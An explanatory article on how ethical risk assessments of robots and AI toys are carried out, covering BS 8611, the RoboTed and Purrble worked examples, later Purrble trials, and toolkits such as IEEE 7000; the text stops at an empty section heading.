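# Ethical risk assessment of new robots and AI products: how it is done, and whether anyone can check that its findings were acted on

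## What is an ethical risk assessment?

An ethical risk assessment is a structured search for ways a robot or AI product might harm people's minds, relationships or privacy, as well as society and the environment. Designers usually carry one out before the product goes on sale. They list the possible sources of harm, judge how serious each one is, and decide what to change. Engineers have long used the same process for physical risks such as burns, crushed fingers and electric shocks. Ethical risk assessment developed in British robotics in the 2010s and is now used on products ranging from toy bears to hospital robots and chatbots.

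One example is Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive that uses generative AI to hold a conversation. Researchers at Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with it at London children's centres. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. When one five-year-old told the toy this, it asked the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested they keep the fun going. One early-years practitioner worried about children growing attached to a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

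An assessor would record that worry as a finding that a child may believe the toy has feelings. The evidence for it is modest. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that the hugs and kisses might simply reflect vivid imaginations. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children at the University of Washington who were curious about AI toys at first but grew frustrated and came to dislike them. An assessment does not have to settle what children believe, because a finding is a plausible risk that someone has identified and written down, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

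### Why ordinary toy testing would miss it

Historically, the focus has been on physical safety. Jenny Gibson, the study's other author, gave Nation News (2026) the example of eyes that a child could pull off and swallow. The European Union's new toy safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), has the same emphasis. It requires manufacturers to assess chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. A laboratory can test for all of these by pulling at seams, setting light to fur and measuring what leaches out of the plastic, without checking how the toy responds when a child says they are sad.

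The regulation mentions mental health in a recital, one of the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose without creating duties of their own. Under the recital, the safety assessment should cover health risks from digitally connected toys "where appropriate", including risks to mental health. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys*, a legal analysis, points out that the regulation offers no method for doing this. The regulation's rules for manufacturers do not apply until 1 August 2030, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that toys must meet the older directive until then. A binding article requires manufacturers whose toys fall under the EU's AI Act to take account of children's "particular vulnerabilities" when assessing hazards. These could include a readiness to believe that a toy feels affection for them, though the article doesn't mention this.

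Robots for adults have a similar gap. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers hazards such as battery charging and unexpected motion. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) notes that the standard does not cover ethical hazards and excludes robot toys. The paper argues that a responsible designer should worry just as much about a user who comes to believe that a robot cares for them, trusts it too much, or loses privacy or dignity because of it.

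### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots from the British Standards Institution (BSI). *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) quotes the guide's definitions. Ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of ethical harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

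The toy's hazard is that it talks as if it had feelings. The harm, which Goodacre describes, is that a child takes her troubles to the toy instead of to a grown-up, the toy misreads them, and she gets comfort from neither. The size of the risk depends on exposure. A child who plays with the toy for ten minutes at nursery, with an adult beside her, runs a much smaller risk than a child who talks to it alone in bed every night, although the hazard is the same.

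For medical devices, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, according to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. The BS 8611 definition instead uses the severity of the exposure. Read literally, it would let a rare but devastating harm count as a small risk. Assessors will almost certainly consider how bad a harm would be, but the definition gives them no rule for weighing its severity.

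BSI (2023) treats every physical hazard as an ethical hazard too. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) explains that this is because most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress. For example, a robot arm that swings close to someone's head can frighten them even if it never touches them.

A mitigation is a change to a product, its use or its terms that is meant to reduce an identified risk. For RoboTed, an imaginary robot bear, Winfield and Winkle suggest a chatbot that avoids any language suggesting feelings. Gabbo's reply to "I love you" shows why somebody has to test such a measure with children. The reply claimed no feelings, so it would have followed that rule, but it was a cold thing to say to a five-year-old. Curio may or may not have intended the reply as a safeguard. BSI also warns, in the scope note of *BS 8611 Robots and robotic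 devices*, that the mitigations proposed in the standard may not be sufficient for every scenario.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation and that someone has decided to accept. There is nearly always some. For example, even if a toy bear never mentions feelings, a child may still believe that it loves her because it has a friendly face or because a grandparent tells her so.

### Where the method came from

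One of the method's two origins is safety engineering, where a risk assessment typically has three stages. According to Winfield and Winkle, these are identifying the hazards, judging how likely and how acceptable the resulting harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. ISO 12100 sets out the procedure in detail for machinery and ISO 14971 does so for medical devices, and BS 8611 refers designers to both. The medical standard goes further than the three stages. BSI's summary of its process includes a duty to monitor whether the control measures are effective, and the contents list of the 2019 edition (ISO, 2019) shows separate clauses for analysing the options, implementing the chosen measure and evaluating the risk that remains.

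The other source of ethical risk assessment is the research ethics committee, a panel that reviews plans for research on human beings before the research starts. Winfield writes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that ethical risk assessment is "essentially what research ethics committees do". According to Ross and Athanassoulis in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, the committee is usually seen as having two jobs: weighing a study's risks against its benefits, and making sure that participants give informed consent. How far it should do the weighing at all is still disputed. UKRIO's *One size fits all research ethics review* says that these committees grew out of medicine and the human sciences because research in those fields could harm participants. Committees can ask for changes to a plan, but an independent committee only gives an opinion,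 and permission to go ahead has to come from elsewhere.

Ethical risk assessment takes its list of hazards, with a control for each, from engineering, and draws on research ethics' long experience of risks to people's dignity and well-being. Independent review and informed consent carried over less well. An ethics committee can review a study from outside the research team, but BSI wrote its guide for designers, managers, operators and systems integrators, who may well be assessing their own product. Volunteers in an experiment can also read a consent form and decline to take part, whereas a five-year-old given a talking bear has no such form.

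BS 8611 began with a 2010 workshop held by two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the participants had little guidance and no obligation to produce anything. They nevertheless produced five Principles of Robotics, which Winfield (2017) reproduces. The fourth applies directly to the toy. It says that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. According to *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, in which the University of the West of England makes the case for its own influence, the principles led to the BSI working group that drafted the standard. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* says that engineers, safety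 experts, ethicists and philosophers contributed. BSI published the standard in April 2016, with deception and anthropomorphism among its listed hazards, and released a revised edition in 2023.

### Assessment, audit and certification

Companies and governments produce several kinds of document that are easy to confuse with an ethical risk assessment.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Example for a talking toy |
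|---|---|---|
| Ethical risk assessment | A search for ethical hazards, a judgement of their risks, and a choice of measures | Designers ask what might follow if a child thinks the toy loves her |
| Impact assessment | A record, often required by law or policy, of whom a system may affect and how | The maker documents whose voices the toy picks up and where the recordings go |
| Audit | An examination against stated criteria, ending in a written opinion | An examiner checks whether the maker deletes recordings as promptly as it promised |
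| Certification | A formal statement that a product meets set requirements | An approved body certifies that the toy meets the legal safety requirements |

In practice, ethical risk assessments and impact assessments overlap, and a good impact assessment may contain most of a risk assessment. An audit differs from both because it checks against criteria set in advance. If the criterion is that the maker has carried out an ethical risk assessment, the auditor can truthfully report that it has, even if the designers ignored every finding.

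Certification depends on having something definite to measure against. BS 8611 is guidance and rules out claims of compliance, so nobody can properly certify a robot to it. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) explain in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that standards gain force when a regulator requires certified compliance before a system may operate, which happens mostly where physical safety is at stake.

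Who does the assessment also matters. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the product is examined either by a customer, such as a chain of nurseries deciding whether to buy the toy, or by a contractor the maker has hired. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both maker and customer examines it.

The EU toy regulation uses both self-assessment and outside examination. Every manufacturer carries out its own safety assessment. If it has applied recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, it may also check its own production. Otherwise an outside body must examine the toy, and must withhold the certificate and require corrections if the toy falls short. So that the body can fail a toy without harming its own interests, it may not design, sell, buy or use the toys it examines, or do consultancy that conflicts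 with its independence, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the results. The manufacturer may still fund the examination, and in some cases an authority can make it pay for an outside test.

### Found, acted on, visible

For any risk in a product, one can ask whether the maker found it, whether the maker acted on it, and whether anyone outside the company can tell. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others.

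Finding ethical risks takes imagination and a team willing to think hard about what could go wrong. Winfield and Winkle therefore call the process subjective and do not promise that it will expose every ethical risk.

A mitigation listed in an assessment reduces the risk only once somebody has built it, it has reached the toy that families have at home, and it works with real children. It may also stop working later. Winfield and Jirotka point out that the usual verification methods rest on the assumption that a system's behaviour never changes, so a check on a system that learns is likely to become invalid once the system has learned something new.

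The Cambridge researchers learned a good deal about Gabbo's behaviour by watching the play sessions. But they could not tell whether Curio had overlooked the danger of a child's misplaced affection or had discussed it at length and accepted it as a residual risk, because the toy would have said the same things in either case.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an invented case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. Winfield and Jirotka are therefore sceptical of what organisations claim about their own ethics. They want to see at least the terms of reference and membership of any ethics board, and evidence of good practice.

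## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

An ethical risk assessment begins with a description of the product. The assessors then identify the hazards, rate the risks and choose measures. The designers change the product, and the assessors repeat the steps on the new version. The assessment of RoboTed, the imaginary robot bear, is a useful worked example because Winfield and Winkle published every row of it. The assessment of Purrble, a soft toy that calms down when a child strokes it, is an example of the same steps applied to a product already on sale.

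### Describing the product

Winfield and Winkle based their bear, RoboTed, on the one in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but reduced its abilities to something closer to what a toy company could build in 2020. RoboTed learns its owner's face and name and turns towards her. It responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories that she can interrupt with questions, and encourages her to sing along. Her parents can also use it to mind her remotely, by watching, listening and speaking through it. It needs cameras in its eyes, motors in its arms and legs, a Wi-Fi connection and a chatbot that runs on remote computers.

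The description has to be this specific because most of the hazards come from the details. The bear can crawl under someone's feet because it has motorised legs, and a stranger might look through its cameras because they are on a Wi-Fi connection. If the designers had left child minding out of the description, the assessors would have had no reason to wonder whether parents might rely on the bear too much.

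### Searching for hazards

The assessors then take the features one at a time and ask what could go wrong. BS 8611 gives them a starting list. The 2016 edition has 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards for RoboTed and sorted them into their own groups (physical, psychological, privacy and security, environmental). They count five of these hazards as additions to the standard, so a team working only from its list could have missed them. The five include weak security, a bear that nobody can repair, and the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost lifelike.

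A list of hazards includes only those that somebody has already thought of. To help people find others, *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the hazard and operability study, a technique that safety engineers use to find physical hazards. It uses seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. A group applies one of the words to one function of the robot and discusses what would follow if the function differed in that way from what the user expects.

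Menon and colleagues tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire. One function they gave Ari was to detect from someone's face and movements that they may be lonely, and offer to set up a video call with a relative. Applying "more" to this function produced seven hazards. Some were obvious, such as the loss of privacy under constant monitoring, but others emerged only after longer discussion. For example, someone whose robot keeps treating them as lonely might begin to doubt their own feelings. Menon and colleagues call this erosion of confidence, and they could not find it in BS 8611. When they applied "opposite", they noticed that Ari treats company as always welcome, although many cultures have customs of seclusion.

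The same words can be applied to the bear. Applying "never" to face recognition identifies the risk that RoboTed one morning fails to recognise its owner, which Winfield and Winkle mention as a source of distress for a child who has grown attached to it. They don't mention the risk identified by applying "early" to the songs, that the bear starts singing at three in the morning.

There is little evidence that guide words help. The only participants in the Ari study were the paper's five authors, and they ran out of time to try every word on every function. They thought they probably would not have found the subtler hazards without the method, but the study had no comparison group working without it.

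### Giving each risk a level

Next the assessors judge how serious each risk is. The table gives ten of RoboTed's thirteen rows, slightly reworded.

| Group | Risk | Level | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A faulty battery or charger overheats or catches fire | Medium | Use ordinary consumer rechargeable batteries instead of lithium-ion ones |
| Psychological | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
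| Psychological | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Psychological | The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when child minding is on, and use the parents' own voices |
| Psychological | Parents come to rely on the child-minding function | High | Remove the function |
| Psychological | The child finds the bear uncanny and fears it | Low | Give it a cartoon voice, and try it out with children early |
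| Privacy and security | Hackers gain control of the sensors and motors | High | Use strong encryption and good password protection |
| Privacy and security | Someone steals images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data at once, in a way that an auditor can check |
| Privacy and security | Nobody can investigate an accident, because the bear keeps no log | High | Build in a secure data logger |
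| Environmental | The bear has a short life because nobody can repair it | Medium | Use replaceable parts, especially the battery |

Winfield and Winkle describe the level as the likelihood that the risk will occur. This is narrower than the BS 8611 definition, which also includes the severity of exposure. The table gives each risk one letter and has no place to record how bad the harm would be.

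The table rates a battery fire medium for likelihood, the same as a bear that nobody can repair, so a designer working from the table alone would have no reason to deal with the fire first. Suppose the assessors also rated severity, counted low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and multiplied the two ratings. A fire in a child's bedroom would surely rate 3 for severity, giving a score of 6, while the unrepairable bear might rate 1, giving a score of 2. Even if the assessors decided that fires were rare and lowered the likelihood to 1, the fire would still score 3, more than the bear. If they rated only likelihood, the same change would move the fire to the bottom of the list, beside the uncanny voice. These severity ratings are only illustrations, and multiplying ranks has known faults, but an assessment clearly has to account for severity somehow.

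In practice, severity entered the assessment through the commentary. Four of the thirteen risks are rated high, and the proposed responses range from better passwords to removing a whole function. Likelihood cannot explain that range. For the parents' reliance on child minding, Winfield and Winkle write that "the risk and its consequences are so great" that the function should perhaps be removed altogether. They do not describe the consequences, but a parent who trusts the bear to keep watch might leave a small child alone for longer than they otherwise would. Winfield and Winkle had severity in mind for this row, but someone who saw only the table would have to guess at it.

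### Choosing measures and changing the design

Some of RoboTed's mitigations add a part or a function, such as the data logger. Others swap a component, restrict what the bear may say, or rely on adults. For example, Winfield and Winkle suggest advising parents to supervise charging. Removing a function, such as child minding, is the most drastic mitigation and the most certain to work, because nobody can rely too much on a function the bear doesn't have.

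Measures can also affect one another, so the designers need to read the whole list before they build anything. If they remove child minding, the bear no longer has two modes. This removes the risk that the child cannot tell who is listening, so the signal and the parents' voices become unnecessary. RoboTed still uses its cameras to recognise faces, however, so a hacker could still look through them. The designers would then assess the new design and ask whether recognising one child's face is worth putting a camera in her bedroom.

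Some measures conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep now" limits playing time by pretending to be tired, but another row would have the chatbot avoid any suggestion that it has feelings. A child who believes that the bear gets sleepy may well believe that it gets sad. Deleting data at once also conflicts with keeping a log for accident investigators. Winfield and Winkle reduce this conflict by storing the log inside the bear and keeping only the last few hours. That log would help after a sudden accident, but it would be much less useful if a child had slowly withdrawn from her family over several months.

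The table also has no column for benefits, which a research ethics committee would weigh. RoboTed's child-minding function is removed without any estimate of its value to, for example, a parent cooking dinner in the next room. This hardly matters for an imaginary toy, but with a robot that helps someone live alone, an assessor who counted only the risks could easily recommend removing what that person most needs.

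### Purrble, a toy already on sale

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, repeated the RoboTed assessment and then applied the method to Purrble, made by the American company Sproutel. They believed this was the first ethical risk assessment of a commercial smart robot toy.

Purrble is a small furry toy with a heartbeat that the child can feel. When it is "anxious", its heartbeat races, and as the child strokes it, the beat slows to a purr. It is meant to help children calm themselves by calming the toy. Sensors detect touch and movement, and a counter adds a point when the child strokes the toy's back and subtracts twenty when she turns it upside down. Purrble has no language or network connection, and it collects no data.

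The assessors began with hazards common to all toys, such as choking, and asked Sproutel, Purrble's maker, how it dealt with them. The company replied that Purrble met international toy safety standards and that it had certificates to confirm this. The assessors accepted the answer and looked only at risks particular to robot toys. That was a sensible way to divide the work, but for the common hazards the assessment relies on the company's word and on certificates that the chapter does not reproduce.

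Winfield and colleagues found twelve risks, seven of them psychological. The most striking is dependency. A child who has learned to calm down with Purrble may become more anxious if the batteries die, a sibling borrows it, or it gets lost. They rated this risk medium and proposed a low-battery indicator and a limit on the time a child spends with the toy.

Another psychological risk was that Purrble could become a symbol of mental health problems, so a child seen with one might face bullying or unwanted questions. The toy might also disturb relationships at home, for example between siblings or in foster families that already have tensions. The assessors did not assign this last risk a single level because it could be low, medium or high depending on the family. They left the question of how to address it to a fuller study.

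The physical risks were more ordinary. The fur over the battery pack was thin, and the toy could hurt someone if an upset child threw it, so they proposed thicker fur or moving the pack. Children in a classroom might also spread an infection through the fur, which couldn't be taken off and washed, so they proposed making it removable. For the environment, they suggested a rechargeable battery, replaceable parts and more sustainable materials.

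The assessors rated over-reliance on Purrble as a "quick fix" low to medium, partly because the toy was new and few people had one. The level here describes the likely harm across the whole population, rather than the risk to a child who owns a Purrble, which doesn't depend on how many other people have one. Anyone who compares levels between two assessments needs to know which of these two things the assessors were rating.

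The assessors also did not always treat the two toys alike. They rated RoboTed's lack of a data log a high risk, but found no privacy or security risks in Purrble, which keeps no log either. This could be defended, since a toy that only vibrates and squeaks leaves much less to investigate than a talking bear. But the assessors do not give that reason, and a reader can spot the difference only by comparing the tables.

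### Did the toy change?

Winfield and colleagues do not report whether Sproutel adopted any of their proposals. They ask whether a company that followed every recommendation could still make an adequate return, but do not answer the question.

Sproutel, the maker, published its Purrble manual in 2021, at about the time of the assessment. The manual tells owners to clean only the surface of the toy, using a slightly damp cloth or a disinfectant wipe on the fur. The wipe at least partly addresses the hygiene risk. The manual doesn't mention a low-battery indicator, but it explains how to replace the two AA batteries, which takes an adult and a screwdriver. Sproutel also encourages parents to make the toy part of the bedtime routine and says that Purrble works best when children care about it. This fits poorly with the advice to limit a child's time with the toy, though Sproutel was not responding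 to that advice, because the manual came out before the chapter.

Later studies offer only hints about whether the toy was changed. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Purrbles to adults who were waiting for treatment. One found the on/off switch awkward to reach and others thought the toy childish, but the researchers mention no redesign. Some of the young people Williams, Townsend and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Purrble Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People With Self-Harm Experiences* said they left the toy at home, partly to keep it clean. This would make sense if the fur still doesn't come off, but it is very weak evidence. Sproutel may have made changes that nobody wrote about, or may have considered the proposals and rejected them for good reasons. Someone with a current Purrble could quickly check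 whether the fur comes off, but that wouldn't show whether the assessment had anything to do with it.

### When the users change

Winfield and colleagues assessed Purrble as a toy for children, and wrote that any new group of users would need another assessment. One trial protocol, *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence*, called for 134 children aged 8 to 10. Researchers have since given the toy to university students with severe anxiety (*Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*) and to people with eating disorders.

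*A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (Williams, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial whose participants differed most from the original users. The trial recruited 153 people aged 16 to 25 who had recently thought about harming themselves. Each worked with a researcher to write a safety plan, which sets out what to do and whom to call in a crisis, and about half also received a Purrble. After 13 weeks, the group with the toy reported less depression, less anxiety and less difficulty managing their emotions, the last by about three points on a scale from 8 to 40. The trial found no significant effect on self-harm and no serious adverse events connected with the toy.

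The old table needs rewriting for these users. A flat battery at bedtime is upsetting for a nine-year-old, but it could be far more serious for a young adult who reaches for the toy to resist an urge to self-harm, as several participants did. One of them told Williams and colleagues, "I wouldn't be here, if I didn't have my Purrble". An assessor could record that as the toy's greatest benefit or as the strongest possible case of dependency, and it is probably both. A flat battery is equally likely for the child and the young adult, so a table that rates only likelihood would miss the difference in severity.

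The interviews with 40 trial participants also allow a rough check on the 2022 predictions, some of which came true. The assessors had feared that the toy could lead to bullying and unwanted questions, and one participant would not use it around other people because doing so would signal distress. The assessors had rated the risk of a child feeling compelled to look after Purrble as low because they judged the toy not too needy. In the trial, however, some participants felt guilty about not using it, and the researchers reassured them that they could switch it off. One interviewee felt guilty about being unable to calm it down.

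Other problems were missing from the 2022 table. About 15 of the 40 participants described the toy as overstimulating or overwhelming, often because of the racing heartbeat and the noises. One transgender participant found that holding the vibrating toy against the body set off gender dysphoria, the distress of having a body that does not match one's gender. The 2022 assessors understandably missed this in a toy for children, but a new assessment would have to look for this kind of risk.

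Research ethics committees approved both 2026 trials, and the self-harm trial had detailed plans for spotting and helping participants in distress. These arrangements protect only the people in a study, not someone who reads about the results and buys a Purrble for a troubled teenager.

The researchers and the assessors also disagree about what counts as a problem. *Introducing a Smart Toy in Eating Disorder Treatment*, a pilot study, describes patients who came to feel responsible for their Purrbles, and treats this as a likely reason they kept using them. The 2022 table lists this feeling as a hazard. The toy works by getting people to care for it, so any redesign that removed the hazard would leave the toy with little use. An assessor can only judge how much caring is too much, and for whom.

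### Who should take part

Designers are poor judges of how a product will affect people unlike themselves. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, and that the same robot may pose less risk to people from one culture than another. They conclude that design teams "cannot rely on their own judgement". Teams should involve potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds.

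The self-harm trial shows what can happen when one group is absent. About half of the participants were transgender or gender diverse. A youth advisory group helped to design the study, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that none of its members had lived experience of being trans. The toy clearly helped cisgender participants to manage their emotions, but its benefit for the others was small and not statistically significant. This comparison was not planned in advance, and the difference between the groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. We also can't know whether a trans adviser would have foreseen the trouble with the vibrations, though other advisers seem less likely to have done so.

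Winfield and Winkle want psychologists and social scientists to help put the right questions to users and interpret the answers. This takes skill when the users are small children. A four-year-old who says that her bear loves her may mean it, may be playing, or may be saying what she thinks the adult wants to hear. Specialists from other fields also help to find hazards. Winfield and colleagues say that the indirect risks of Purrble, such as trouble between siblings, were hard to find from BS 8611 alone, and they credit co-authors from fields including psychology, ethics and social robotics with finding them.

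Lay people can contribute from the start if the method allows it. Menon and colleagues argue that people should not have to learn engineering vocabulary to voice an ethical concern, and plain guide words such as "more" and "never" are meant to spare them that. So far this is mostly a hope, because in all three published examples (RoboTed, Purrble and Ari) the researchers who wrote the paper searched for the hazards themselves.

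The Purrble assessors also already knew the product. One of them, Petr Slovák, led the university research that the toy came from, according to Chubinidze and colleagues. Someone in that position knows things that no outsider does, but also has an obvious reason to think well of the toy. A team can use that knowledge and guard against the bias by including people who have no stake in the product.

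### When to do it again

Winfield and Winkle suggest that the design team makes its first assessment early and in-house, then shares it with groups of users once there is something for them to try. Assessing early matters because the bear is easier to change while it is still a drawing. The team can then settle whether to remove the child minder in a meeting, whereas removing it after launch would take a feature away from parents who have paid for it. But users who join only at the trial stage have no say in the big decisions made earlier, which is a reason to show at least a few of them the first specification.

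After that, any change to the product is a reason to reassess it. RoboTed's chatbot runs on remote computers, so its maker could change what the bear says overnight. Sproutel sets Purrble's software permanently at the factory, so each toy will behave the same way for as long as it works. If the company added a network connection or began to store data, Winfield and colleagues would want the privacy and security risks considered again.

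Risks can grow even when the toy stays the same. Winfield and colleagues expected the disposable electronics to become a bigger environmental problem as sales rose, and thought the stigma would increase as people became familiar with the toy. When the first child takes a Purrble to school, her classmates see only a furry toy, but a few years later they may know what it is for.

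## Which toolkits exist, and what does each ask of its users?

Winfield and Winkle assessed RoboTed using their own judgement and a list of hazards from BS 8611. A design team can choose among hundreds of standards, checklists, questionnaires and workshop exercises. With nearly all of them, people answer questions about a product and write the answers down, but the instruments differ much more in what happens to the answers afterwards. The table compares eight of the better-known instruments.

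| Instrument | What users do | What they end up with | What obliges them to act, or to show that they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 (UK, 2016 and 2023) | Search a robot for ethical hazards, starting from a list | A table of hazards, risks and mitigations | Nothing |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Collect the values of the people affected and turn them into design requirements | A register that links each requirement to a value | Nothing, unless the organisation commits itself to the standard |
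| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Assess how an AI system could affect people and society | An impact assessment | Nothing in the guidance itself |
| ALTAI (EU, 2020) | Answer a checklist on seven requirements | A chart of self-rated results | Nothing |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, 2023) | Work towards a chosen set of 72 outcomes | Whatever records the organisation decides to keep | Nothing |
| Microsoft's impact assessment template (2022) | Fill in a form on uses, people affected and harms | A completed form with a sign-off | Company policy, for Microsoft's own teams |
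| Ethics Canvas (Ireland) | Discuss nine boxes on a large sheet | A sheet of notes | Nothing |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answer 106 scored questions | A score and an impact level | A government directive, for federal departments |

### BS 8611

The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards. In the societal group, Winfield mentions deception, loss of trust, addiction and loss of employment. Menon and colleagues compared their findings about the robot Ari with the standard and found matches for lack of informed consent, dehumanisation and lack of respect for cultural diversity. They found no match for what they called lack of associative control. For example, a robot that offers company only when someone looks unhappy may teach that person to think of company as a remedy for unhappiness.

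A four-page table lists the hazards, each with the risk that follows from it, a mitigation, a comment and a way to check the mitigation. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reproduces a row about a robot that wrongly trusts a human, where the risk is that a malicious or inadequate person controls it. To mitigate this, designers should give the robot a model of appropriate human control and make sure it can reach a safe state, then check their work through software verification and expert guidance.

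Winfield and Winkle left the checking column out of RoboTed's tables, so for most of the bear's risks a reader learns what to build but not how to test it. The standard suggests six ways of checking a measure, including user trials, software verification, expert advice and legal review. These can produce different results for the same measure. Engineers might verify that RoboTed's chatbot never mentions feelings, while children in user trials still say that the bear loves them. According to the standard, validation results may differ between users, and a proper check needs a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to get.

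The standard has two rules on how much risk is acceptable. Designers should make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. The comparison with a human works well enough for a robot that lifts patients or delivers parcels. It's much harder to apply to a talking toy bear, because no human does the same job. A babysitter can also tell stories and sing, but she isn't a toy that a child keeps and hugs to sleep every night.

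As in machine safety, designers should first try to remove a hazard from the design and use safeguards only when that is impracticable. The section on instructions and warnings includes a caution that some users will not be able to read or understand them, as would be the case with a toy for three-year-olds.

BSI revised the guide because new types of robots, with new ethical hazards, had appeared since 2016. The 2023 edition updates the hazard table and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. The revision was probably modest, since *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2023) has 30 pages, only two more than the 2016 edition. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) cites the new edition and still describes 20 hazards in four groups, but it quotes Winfield's 2019 description of the old edition,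 so it is weak evidence that the number stayed the same.

The foreword to the 2016 edition of BS 8611 forbids claims of compliance. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, class BS 8611 as a guideline, a type of standard that does not require any specific course of action. They add that a contract can make a voluntary standard a commercial necessity. A chain of nurseries, for example, could require its toy supplier to carry out a BS 8611 assessment, but it would have to specify what it wanted to see, because a promise to "comply with BS 8611" would not commit the supplier to any specific action.

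Teams also have to work out much of the method for themselves. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* reports that researchers developing a nursing robot found the structure helpful but got little advice on how to carry out each step.

### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, a standard from the professional body the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, applies to any kind of system. Its users start with what people value and later consider hazards as threats to those values. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* describes four main processes: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, identifying requirements, and risk-based design. A further process covers transparency.

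Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain the approach with two voice assistants. When an American user told Alexa "I am so sad" in 2017, it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian assistant from Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event". Spiekermann and Winkler doubt that the developers had thought about which value, compassion or toughness, they wanted to pass on to, for example, a child growing up with the device. Curio's designers faced the same choice with Gabbo, though they may not have noticed it.

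Under IEEE 7000, the team would ask a broad group of people with a stake in the product what good or harm would follow if many people used it (utilitarianism), how it would affect its users' character in the long run (virtue ethics), and which of the team's own principles it might threaten (duty ethics). A team may add a question from the culture where it plans to sell. In three case studies, participants answering these questions each came up with 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform might violate a value and 63 values it might promote.

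The team is supposed to do this without looking at a ready-made list of principles, because a list can steer people towards what is already on it. Spiekermann and Winkler's evidence is an exercise about a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop for older people. Students who had read a list that included privacy decided that privacy was the main issue, while students who had instead visited the shop and talked to its customers chose helpfulness. This is a fair warning to anyone who starts from the list in BS 8611, although talking to the customers may have made more difference than not reading the list.

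The team then groups the values, uses law and philosophy to fill in what participants missed, and asks managers and stakeholder representatives to rank the groups. It turns each value into "ethical value requirements" and records them in a Value Register, ideally with a testable threshold. Engineers derive the technical requirements from these ethical value requirements.

For a talking toy, the value might be comfort, and one aspect of it that a sad child should get comfort from a person. The requirement could be that the toy suggests finding a grown-up whenever a child says she is sad. The threshold could be that it does so for at least 95 of 100 recordings of real three-year-olds. Gabbo, which misheard "I'm sad", might well have failed such a test. (The toy requirement and its threshold are invented here, but they have the form the standard calls for.)

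The register lets someone trace a value to the feature that serves it, or a feature back to the value behind it. In principle, this makes IEEE 7000 the best of these instruments for checking whether a team acted on what it found. But some requirements are about the organisation, such as hiring enough shop staff to answer customers who press a help button, and nobody could check those by testing the software. An outsider would also need to see the register, which a company can keep private.

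Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so she is naturally sympathetic to it. The version that ISO adopted in 2022, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), carries IEEE's usual notice that use of its standards is "wholly voluntary". The text is easy to obtain through IEEE's GET program (IEEE, 2021), whereas BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) costs £232.

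### Guidance, checklists and forms

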